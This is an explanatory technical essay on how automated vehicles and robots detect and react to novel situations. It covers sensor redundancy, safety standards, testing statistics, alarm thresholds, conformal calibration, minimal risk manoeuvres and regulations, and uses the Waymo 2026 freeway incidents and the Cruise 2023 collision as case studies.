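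Redundant sensing channels are a good way to handle novelty that affects a sensor's signal, such as unusually thick fog or glare, but only if the channels stay separate. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that many cars combine camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture of the surroundings. Mud on the camera lens can then corrupt the only picture the car uses, even though the sensors' fields of view overlap. The alternative is two channels that can each support safe driving alone, for example one with cameras and one with radar and lidar.

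Using different kinds of sensors helps much less when the signal is clear but its meaning is new. Camera, lidar and radar may all record an overturned lorry well, but if the three networks interpreting the recordings were trained on the same test drives, none of them may have learned what an overturned lorry looks like. A program that checks whether lidar points rise above the road surface needs no examples of lorries and could still detect an obstacle. Its advantage comes from solving a different and simpler problem, not just from avoiding machine learning, since Knight and Leveson's programs also involved no learning and still failed together.

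Few studies have measured how much independence such differences restore. Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles, which lowered the average correlation to about 0.25. At that level, a second channel with an error rate of one in 1,000 would bring the joint rate to about one in 4,000. This removes three quarters of the errors, which is useful but far less than the thousandfold reduction that independent channels would give. The angles only stood in for real sensors, and a camera and a radar may well do better.

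In Nagao and Machida's simulator, five cameras mounted up to 60 centimetres from the car's centre line all fed the same detector. At least one of the five results was right in 90.3% of cases, compared with 95.6% when five different detectors shared one camera image. Some of the difference arose because the outer cameras could not see every object fully. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) sensibly concludes that designers should judge redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number of sensors. However, designers cannot check in advance whether it covers an unknown situation.

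### Functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality

Automotive standards treat broken parts and inadequate designs as separate problems. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when every part works as built but the system's specification, design or capability is insufficient for the situation.

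*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to cameras, lidar and radar. Damaged hardware, misaligned sensors and errors in a sensor's own software are faults under ISO 26262. Interference from the environment, such as fog that scatters laser light, falls under ISO 21448. A mechanic can replace a damaged sensor, but a recogniser that never learned a certain road sign has no broken part, so its makers have to add data, change the design or restrict where the car may drive.

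The definitions of fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational belong to functional safety. Stolte and colleagues assume that the specification is sufficient, that the technology's limits have been fully considered, and that a system without faults can always maintain a safe state.

Novelty can violate all of these assumptions. Suppose a car in perfect working order drives towards the overturned lorry without recognising it. The car has no fault, so it would count as operational under the definitions. It is also plainly not in a safe state, so its operability should be −1, but the taxonomy has no term for a fault-free system with that value. A car that stops safely when it meets something new can still be called fail-safe towards novelty by analogy. But each of these terms holds for a stated set of faults, and nobody can list the corresponding set of novel situations.

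The mechanism that activates a spare has the same gap. The selector in the Safe Halt design, for example, responds to the health of the car's other parts, and every part may be working properly when the car faces the lorry. Unless a novelty detector or some other check triggers the switch, the emergency plan stays unused.

### What testing can and cannot prove

Engineers can list faults and cause them on purpose. Possenti and colleagues published a toolkit of 94 routines that imitate disturbances in recorded sensor data: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four levels of severity, and a developer can run a fault detector against each one. Schmid used model checking on the logic that activates a backup after a fault. In model checking, a program searches all the states that a model of the system can reach for any that break a safety requirement.

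Neither method extends to unknown situations. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) notes that designers cannot model aspects of the environment they don't know about and must rely on their expectations of what could happen. A scene that an engineer can describe well enough to simulate is no longer unknown. Simulation can therefore test a car on millions of unusual scenes, but only those that its designers, or the programs they wrote to generate scenes, can produce.

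What remains is to sample situations and count how often harm occurs. Suppose the true harm rate is q per trial. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with such a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the q for which this chance equals 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Ruling out a rate of harmful outcomes above one in a million takes about three million independent trials with no harmful outcome. Thirty video frames from the same second are closer to one independent trial than to thirty.

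For fatal accidents, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate from 2019 German traffic data that human drivers cover at least 250 million kilometres per fatal accident they cause. To show that an automated car is no worse than human drivers, its maker would need to test it for about 750 million kilometres without it causing a fatal accident. The researchers then add stricter requirements, including that the car be at least ten times safer than a person. Even under their most favourable assumptions, testing the perception system directly would require 1.5 trillion labelled images.

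Redundancy can reduce the testing required if the channels fail independently, but proving that their correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Two independent channels each need an error rate of only one in 1,000 for a joint rate of one in a million, and a few thousand trials can establish each channel's rate. Under the same favourable assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent channels would reduce the 1.5 trillion images to about 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 raises the requirement to about 37 billion. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli at NASA likewise concluded that, at the failure rates life-critical systems require, experiments cannot establish that separately written versions of conventional software fail independently.

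The 3/n bound also holds only for the kinds of situation in the sample. Chen found no question that every model got wrong among 130 multiple-choice science questions, so the rule puts the rate of such questions below about 2.3%. When Chen asked 79 questions from the same test without the answer options, every model failed on the same 10, or 12.7%. The scientific content had not changed, but the earlier bound no longer applied. Similarly, a carmaker that records no harm in 3,000 independent simulated encounters with strange obstacles can claim a harm rate below one in 1,000 for obstacles like those, but not for a flooded underpass or a police officer directing traffic by hand.

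## When an alarm should change what the system does

Whether a system should react when a detector raises an alarm depends on how likely harm is, how bad it would be, how much the reaction would help, and what problems the reaction would cause. A car that ignores the alarm may hit something, but one that brakes at every alarm will delay its passengers and surprise the driver behind, often for no reason.

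### The reaction threshold

Suppose that continuing as before causes harm of size H with probability p. The expected harm of continuing is then pH. A reaction costs c, which the system pays whether or not the danger was real, and leaves a fraction r of the risk in place. Its expected total cost is c + rpH. Reacting is the better choice when

pH > c + rpH, or equivalently p > c / (H(1 − r))

Each term needs some care:

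- p is the probability of harm given everything the system knows, including the alarm. A novelty score is not a probability of harm, although it can help to estimate one.
- H is the size of the harm, in the same unit as c. It grows with speed and with the number of people nearby.
- c includes lost time and any new danger that the reaction creates, such as a rear-end collision.
- r is 0 if the reaction removes the risk completely and 1 if it doesn't help at all. As r approaches 1, the threshold grows without limit, so even a cheap reaction isn't worth making. A late alarm raises r, because less of the harm is still avoidable.

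For example, a car on a motorway can slow down or stop in its lane. The numbers are made up, and H is 1,000 units.

| Reaction | Cost c | Fraction of risk left r | Better than continuing when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0.5 | 10 / (1,000 × 0.5) = 2% |
| Stop in lane | 180 | 0.1 | 180 / (1,000 × 0.9) = 20% |

Stopping costs so much here because the traffic behind is fast. (The next section covers the costs of a stop.)

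The 20% threshold is for choosing between stopping and continuing, but the car can also slow down. Stopping carries a penalty 170 units higher than slowing and removes a further 0.4 of the risk, so it is the better choice only when p exceeds 170 / (1,000 × 0.4), or 42.5%. The car should continue when p is below 2%, slow down between 2% and 42.5%, and stop above that.

Any fixed threshold implies a numerical value for the harm of an injury, even though many engineers would rather not assign one. If this car switched from slowing to stopping whenever p exceeded 1%, its designers would in effect be setting H at 170 / (0.01 × 0.4), or 42,500 units, instead of 1,000.

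The formula's result is only as reliable as its inputs, and all of them are uncertain in a novel situation. A designer may know from crash data how much stopping helps when there is a stationary obstacle ahead, but stopping on a railway crossing could make things worse, which would mean an r above 1.

### Most alarms are false when danger is rare

Suppose one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95% of dangerous scenes and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. Both figures sound good. In 100,000 scenes, the detector will produce the following results:

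- Of the 100 dangerous scenes, it catches 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 99,900 harmless scenes, it raises an alarm on 999.
- It raises 1,094 alarms in total, and 95 of them are real, which is 8.7%.

If one scene in 1,000 is dangerous, a detector that flags 95% of dangerous scenes and 1% of harmless ones will raise more false alarms than real ones. The autoencoder by Rausch and colleagues missed none of its test digits or letters, but its false alarm rate was 20%. With danger that rare, only about one in 200 of its alarms would be real, even if it never missed a danger.

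For simplicity, assume that continuing through a dangerous scene always causes 1,000 units of harm. Under this assumption, p is 8.7% after an alarm, which is above the threshold for slowing and far below the one for stopping. The table compares four policies over the 100,000 scenes, using the harm values from the motorway example. In the last policy, the car slows at the first alarm, checks again, and stops only if the second check also raises an alarm. The second check has the same error rates as the first, but its errors are independent.

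| Policy | Total cost in units |
|---|---|
| Never react | 100,000 |
| Stop at every alarm | about 211,000 |
| Slow down at every alarm | about 63,000 |
| Slow down, then stop after a second alarm | about 44,000 |

Stopping at every alarm is more than twice as bad as having no detector. Slowing down first works better because it is mild enough to be worth doing on weak evidence, and it gives the car time to collect stronger evidence before it does anything more disruptive. If every response used the same threshold, the designers would have to choose between stopping too often and doing nothing about moderately worrying scenes.

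The last policy's advantage depends on the second check providing new information. If the two checks err independently, 90% of double alarms are real. But if the car runs the same network on the next camera image, whatever caused the first false alarm is probably still in view. If half of the false alarms repeat, only 15% of double alarms are real, and the policy costs about 128,000 units, more than never reacting. A second check should therefore use a different sensor, a different method or a clearly better view, for the same reasons as redundant channels.

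Knowing more about the location can help as much as a better detector. If a road authority has announced overnight work on a stretch of motorway, perhaps one scene in ten there is dangerous. With the same error rates, 91% of the detector's alarms would then be correct, and the car could reasonably stop or take another road at the first one.

What engineers count as one scene also matters. A false alarm rate of 1% per camera image, at ten images a second, would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Engineers can't use a figure in the formula without knowing whether it is per image, per minute or per trip.

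### Unfamiliar input and failure are different targets

The calculation so far assumed a detector of danger, whereas a novelty detector looks for unfamiliar input. Researchers usually test a monitor by mixing familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measuring how well it separates them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that researchers should instead measure how well the monitor flags inputs on which the model is wrong, familiar or not, which they call out-of-model-scope detection. In their experiments, good results at separating unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors this way did not identify the one that caught errors best.

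A made-up example with 1,000 images shows how large the difference can be.

| | Classifier is right | Classifier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 900 familiar images | 855 | 45 |
| 100 unfamiliar images | 60 | 40 |

A perfect novelty detector flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar images. It catches 40 of the classifier's 85 errors, or 47%, and the classifier got the other 60 flagged images right. No improvement in novelty detection could change these results.

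The robot results on LIBERO-Plus follow the same pattern. OpenVLA-OFT still completed most tasks against a new background but failed most of them when its arm started in a different pose. A perfect novelty detector would flag both changes. If the robot stopped at every flag, most of the runs it stopped for a new background would have succeeded, while most of those it stopped for a new starting pose would have failed.

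Some errors also cause no harm. The car that misreads a rare sign lifting a speed limit only arrives later. The p in the threshold formula is the probability of harm, so designers have to estimate both how often an unfamiliar input leads to an error and how often that error hurts someone.

Recent detectors for robot policies target failure more directly. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the internal activity of vision-language-action models, recorded during both successful and failed runs. It produces a single score for how likely the current run is to fail. They tested it with three robot models on tasks absent from its training, and also measured how early it gave its warnings. Timing matters because r is 1 if the alarm comes after the robot has dropped a jar, even if the alarm is accurate.

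By contrast, the detector in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) learns only from successful runs and treats a sequence of unusual observations and planned actions as a sign of failure. This is practical because robots that work well produce few failures to learn from, and deliberately causing failures such as car crashes to collect examples is undesirable.

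The two approaches are better used together than as alternatives, because neither solves the problem completely. A detector that learns from failures may not recognise a new kind of failure, because that failure is outside its own training. One that learns only from successes uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for failure, which brings back the mismatch that Guérin and colleagues described. It can flag a run that succeeds in an unusual way, or accept one that fails while looking normal.

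### Calibration by conformal prediction

A detector's score has no natural unit, so engineers have to decide which value should raise an alarm. Both robot detectors use conformal prediction for this, a statistical method that sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Engineers record n successful runs that they did not use to train the detector.
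2. For each run, they note the highest score that the detector gave at any point.
3. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate, α.
4. They sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. In operation, the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds that threshold.

With 99 runs and α at 5%, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. If a new successful run resembles the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in one of the top five places, which has a 5% chance. This argument doesn't depend on how the detector works or how its scores are distributed, so the guarantee holds even for a useless detector.

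For α at 5%, engineers need at least 19 runs, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the end of the list. The 5% is an average over all the sets of runs they might have recorded, so a particular threshold based on 99 runs could easily have an actual false alarm rate of 3% or 7%.

Calibrating on successful runs limits only how often the detector flags a successful run. The detector may still miss many failures, and when failures are rare, most of its alarms may still be false. To limit misses, engineers can apply the same procedure to recordings of dangerous runs, setting the threshold so that at most 5% of them score below it. This requires at least 19 dangerous runs, which engineers may have to simulate.

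All of this assumes exchangeability, which means that the recorded runs and the new run are so alike in origin that shuffling their order would not change any probabilities. A novel situation breaks this assumption because it comes from somewhere the recordings did not cover.

The damage this does depends on which error the engineers limited. The limit on false alarms applies to familiar conditions, the only ones in which a false alarm about novelty can occur. If the alarm rate rises well above 5% after a fleet enters a new city, that is evidence that something has changed. Many of the alarms may be harmless, and the cars may stop too often, but somebody can notice the increase.

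The limit on misses fails in a more dangerous way. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on 200 simulated scenes with pedestrians and stray objects, and it misses at most 5% of scenes like those. That limit doesn't cover a flooded underpass, which may score too low to trigger an alarm because the water looks like wet asphalt. Without an alarm, nobody has a reason to look.

Even a software update can break exchangeability. If the new version brakes earlier or keeps further to the right, its cameras will record slightly different scenes and the scores will shift. Engineers need to recalibrate after significant updates and after any change to how the system reacts to an alarm.

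### Waymo's freeway incidents in 2026

In 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had two kinds of incident that are relevant to how a system goes from detecting a problem to reacting to it. One involved a flooded road, and the other involved closed freeway lanes.

The flood is the clearer case. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) places the event in San Antonio during extreme weather.

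The car had detected the hazard and slowed down, which is the first step of a graded reaction, but it had not taken the second. Slowing down leaves much of the risk in place if the car then drives into deep water. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, stopped them from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood.

Waymo's second filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes the freeway incidents, which began in Phoenix. In one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, Waymo's cars drove past signs announcing ramp closures and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how its cars handled closures.

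On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Police followed one of the cars, whose passenger, Elliot Slade, was about five minutes into a trip on Highway 101. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," Slade said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026).

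The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight against other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might be in such a zone, a response to weak evidence that does little harm if the detection is wrong. Waymo made it easier for remote staff to assist a car that had entered a zone, and improved how its cars handled construction known in advance.

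According to Waymo's NHTSA filing, its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), a local news report, puts the return in late July, which may be when the wider service resumed.

The changes did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three Waymo cars entered freeway lanes that workers had closed with cones. These are probably the same three cars that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

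Another Waymo car then tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, for instance while a crew removes debris (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Potter describes a video in which the car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated (*A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, 2026). Officers closed the gap, and the car moved back into line. Rivers adds that it had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

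News reports disagree about the dates. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter puts the Burlingame closure on 5 November and the traffic break on the next day. In *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, Maxwell (2026) wrote on Wednesday 11 November that the traffic break had happened the day before. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, dates both incidents to "last week". The later dates, 9 and 10 November, fit the recall notice better. They would also mean that the cars entered the Burlingame closure after the software update meant to reduce such events.

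The DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways, effective 11 November. It cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers and equipment present. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, but Waymo can still operate on surface streets.

Waymo then paused its freeway service nationwide, which also affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It said the construction zone encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and that it was working with officials to resume freeway driving. Potter also quotes the company as calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo planned to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

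On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a fix. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic, and followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for that problem on 6 November.

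Before treating these events as ignored alarms, we have to check the public record for whether the cars flagged the scenes at all. Waymo wrote that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area in May, it wrote that its cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These explanations call for different fixes. If a car doesn't recognise a closure and no other check raises an alarm, changing its reaction threshold won't help, and it needs better detection. If it recognises the closure but gives another hazard more weight, its detector may be fine, and the error lies in how it compares consequences and risks.

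The evidence for November is no clearer. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which covers both detection and response. The car in the traffic-break video might have hesitated because of a novelty alarm, but it could equally have been an ordinary planner waiting for a gap to widen. Slade told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, which isn't evidence of an alarm either. Settling the question would require the cars' logs, with the detector scores and the planner's choices at each moment.

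The scenes also may not have been novel. Construction zones are common, and Waymo had spent weeks improving its software for them after the May incidents. The cars may have encountered an unfamiliar arrangement of cones or handled a familiar one badly. Traffic breaks are rarer, but the California Highway Patrol uses them routinely.

Before the DMV lifts the order, Waymo must provide evidence that its vehicles can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and also respond to them safely, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*.

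## Stopping and the minimal risk condition

When a road vehicle has to do more than slow down after an alarm, the usual plan is to stop. Engineers call the planned end state the minimal risk condition, and the driving that leads to it the minimal risk manoeuvre. A vehicle can carry out this manoeuvre exactly as designed and still hurt someone.

### What the terms mean

The standard definition of a minimal risk condition comes from J3016, which sets out the engineering body SAE International's levels of driving automation. At level 3, the car drives itself but a person must take over when prompted, while at levels 4 and 5 the car has to manage without that person. The 2021 version defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition to which a user or the driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The Stanford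 Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it more simply as where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped.

J3016 calls the driving that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition "dynamic driving task fallback". The term "minimal risk manoeuvre" is more common, and ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) uses it for a fallback that the driving system performs itself. The standard sets requirements for the two simplest types: a straight stop, in which the car brakes without steering to follow its lane, and an in-lane stop, in which it steers to follow the lane as it brakes.

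Earlier versions of J3016 did not mention stopping, so authors interpreted "minimal risk condition" differently. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019) lists three such conditions, of which only the last resembles a stop: the human operator has taken over, the vehicle continues with limited capabilities, or the function has ended and can safely switch off.

The definition also sets no standard for how good the stopping place must be. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) points out this gap and sorts the possible stops into two groups. If the vehicle can still steer, brake, accelerate and respond to objects well enough, it leaves the traffic lane and parks; otherwise, it stops in its path. BSI, the British standards body, gives an example of each in its glossary entry *Minimal risk condition*. A car with a minor sensor fault pulls onto the hard shoulder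 of a highway, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar halts at once.

Standards disagree on whether a minimal risk condition counts as safe. According to Stolte and colleagues, the draft of ISO 21448 equates it with a safe state, but the technical report ISO/TR 4804 keeps the two apart. ISO/TR 4804's approach is better because a minimal risk condition is only the least risky option the vehicle still has, whereas a safe state has to meet a fixed limit on risk. If every remaining option is dangerous, the least dangerous one may still exceed that limit.

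Designers need several minimal risk conditions, ranked by preference. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for such hierarchies because a vehicle can lose its abilities in many ways.

### What the rules require in late 2026

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver looks away but stays available. If the car is expected to leave its operating conditions soon, for instance because the motorway ends, the system must request a driver takeover early enough that the car could still stop before that point. If the change is unexpected, the system must make the request as soon as it detects the change. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though a severe failure can trigger it immediately.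 The system switches on the hazard lights and brakes the car to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

A broader regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, also covers vehicles without a driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice. Officials have already held a workshop on how to apply the regulation and a companion text for countries outside the UN type-approval system, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

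The new regulation uses the term "mitigated" risk condition, which implies a weaker guarantee than "minimal". It relies on the maker's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service more than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). It specifies when a vehicle must reach the condition but not how. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. An SAE proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) adds that a vehicle that has left its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules.

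The reporting duties are weaker than this aim. Makers must report when a vehicle fails to reach the minimal risk condition. SAE notes in its comments in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that this duty does not cover a vehicle that reaches the condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other traffic on the way. It also notes that the regulation does not define "unsafe place". Regulators who count only failures to stop would therefore miss many unsafe stops.

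China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, if the user of a level 3 car does not take over, the car must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so.

California leaves more to the manufacturer. Its 2018 deployment rules called for companies to describe how their cars react outside their operating conditions. A car could hand over to a driver, move to a minimal risk condition, leave the travel lanes, or keep going until it reached a place to stop. The state finalised a major revision on 28 April 2026. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes stricter duties on permits, safety cases and reporting. Some provisions applied immediately and others take effect in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous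 Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### The case for stopping

All of these rules treat stopping as the last resort that is always available. The best argument for that makes four claims:

1. A standing machine does little harm.
2. The machine can reach standstill without the component that is in trouble.
3. It can stay there for as long as necessary.
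4. Everyone around it can cope with a stationary machine.

If all four hold, stopping doesn't require the machine to understand what is new about the situation, an advantage few other reactions share. A car can brake for an object without knowing whether it is an overturned lorry or part of a film set. Nobody has to list the possible situations in advance either.

How well the four claims hold depends on the machine. All four come close to holding for an industrial robot arm. They hold for a car in some places, and almost none of them hold for an aeroplane in flight.

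### Does a standing machine do little harm?

A moving car can do harm because of its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times its speed squared. A 2,000 kg car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) carries 225,000 joules. At half that speed it carries a quarter of the energy. A stationary car carries none, which is a strong reason to stop when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

A stopped car endangers the people behind it because of the difference in speed. Suppose a car has stopped in a motorway lane, and a driver approaches at 30 m/s (108 km/h). If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², the approaching car needs 120 metres to stop, 45 during the reaction time and 75 under braking. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 100 metres away, the two cars collide at about 15 m/s. The crash would not have happened without the stop, even though the stopped car contributed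 no energy to it.

Stopping is safe on a slow street, may not be on a fast road, and is dangerous in a few places, such as a level crossing with a train approaching. A car that stops because it does not recognise its surroundings may have trouble identifying which of these places it is in. A map helps because its record of crossings, tunnels and hard shoulders does not depend on the car's cameras.

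### Reaching standstill without the impaired component

A car doesn't stop when the alarm sounds. If it travels at speed v, takes time t to detect the problem and switch to the stopping plan, and then brakes at b, the distance is

d = vt + v²/(2b)

If the car is travelling at 15 m/s, takes 0.6 seconds for detection and switching, and then brakes at 5 m/s², it covers 9 metres before the brakes act and 22.5 metres while braking. It stops after 31.5 metres and 3.6 seconds.

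| Speed | Before the brakes act | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 3 m | 2.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 9 m | 22.5 m | 31.5 m |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 18 m | 90 m | 108 m |

The system has to steer the car for the whole of that distance. The straight stop in ISO's standard is the least demanding option because it does not rely on perception to follow the lane. It works well on a straight road. On a bend with a radius of 150 metres, however, a car that goes straight on for 31.5 metres ends up about 3.3 metres to the side of its intended path. That is nearly a full lane width, and it puts the car in the oncoming lane or off the road. An in-lane stop avoids this, but it depends on lane recognition, which may be what has failed.

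Designers can have the normal software plan the emergency path in advance, as in the Safe Halt system. This works well if the computer suddenly shuts down. It works less well in an unfamiliar situation, because software that has been misreading the scene for two seconds before the alarm may have planned the emergency path from the same misreading.

Braking can still be worthwhile when the car is too close to an obstacle to stop in time. If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes for an obstacle 25 metres ahead, it hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s, with 29% of its original kinetic energy.

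A gentler manoeuvre relies much more on the impaired system. Under Regulation 157, a car at 130 km/h whose driver does not respond travels 361 metres during the ten-second wait and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it has to drive itself for more than half a kilometre after detecting that it should hand over. That is fine when the reason for the handover is a motorway exit two kilometres ahead, but not when the car can no longer interpret the road, because it then can't be trusted to drive that distance.

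This makes the first two claims conflict. The hard shoulder is a less dangerous place to stop than the middle lane, but to get there the car must change lanes, check for other vehicles and judge the space. Reaching a better stopping place therefore depends more on working perception.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. Their reports, published in January 2024, describe what followed:

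1. The Cruise car braked, but it still struck the woman and ran over her.
2. It came to a stop.
3. Its software detected a collision but classified it as an impact to the side of the car.
4. For that kind of collision, the programmed response was to pull over rather than stay put.
5. The car moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath.

The woman survived with serious injuries. A camera on the car's left side captured her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs during the pull-over but never classified or tracked them.

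The car detected an abnormal event, selected a minimal risk manoeuvre and carried it out, and the manoeuvre dragged a person along the road. No brake, motor or steering part failed. The car had already been stationary, and it pulled over to reach a better stopping place. Moving could improve on staying put only if the car had correctly identified what was around and beneath it, which it had not.

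A car should sometimes move after a collision. After a scraped bumper, for example, pulling over clears the lane and protects everyone inside. But moving when someone is trapped does far more harm than staying put when nobody is. If, to use made-up figures, blocking a lane does 10 units of harm and dragging a trapped person does 100,000, the reaction threshold from the previous section favors staying put whenever the chance that someone is under the car is above one in 10,000. Few vehicles can rule out a trapped person with that much confidence straight after hitting something they did not identify.

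The case is also limited as evidence about novelty alarms, because the car responded to a collision signal and nothing in the findings above shows that a novelty detector flagged the scene. The case does show that a safety routine can be wrong about the scene, like any other part of the driving software.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay still after a collision like this one.

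### Staying stopped

A parked car with its brake on uses hardly any energy and can stay in place for days. Its safety there depends on the surroundings, which can change. A car that stops at the edge of a flooded road may be in deep water an hour later.

Risk also accumulates while the car waits. Suppose it could drive on slowly to the next exit, which takes D minutes and carries a risk of k per minute. Or it could stop on the shoulder and wait T minutes for help, at a risk of h per minute. Stopping is the safer choice when

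hT < kD

If the exit is 4 minutes away and help takes 40, stopping is safer only if a minute of slow driving is more than ten times as dangerous as a minute on the shoulder. A company can change this result without changing the car's software by getting help there in 10 minutes instead of 40. After a novelty alarm, the ratio between the two dangers, k, is harder to know than the times. If the car may be misreading everything in front of it, k could be so large that stopping is safer even with a long wait.

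### Can other people cope?

The safety of most stops depends partly on other road users, who usually steer round the vehicle. A single stationary car on a wide street is a minor nuisance.

An autonomous car that stops can block the traffic behind it. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a driver who sat behind two stationary Waymo cars at a traffic light for 50 minutes. In her May 2026 video, she filmed herself through ten green phases as a queue grew behind her, before she called 911. The report doesn't explain why the cars stood still, so they may not have been reacting to an unfamiliar situation. But a human driver who had broken down would at least have got out, while the people behind the Waymos had nobody to wave at or shout to.

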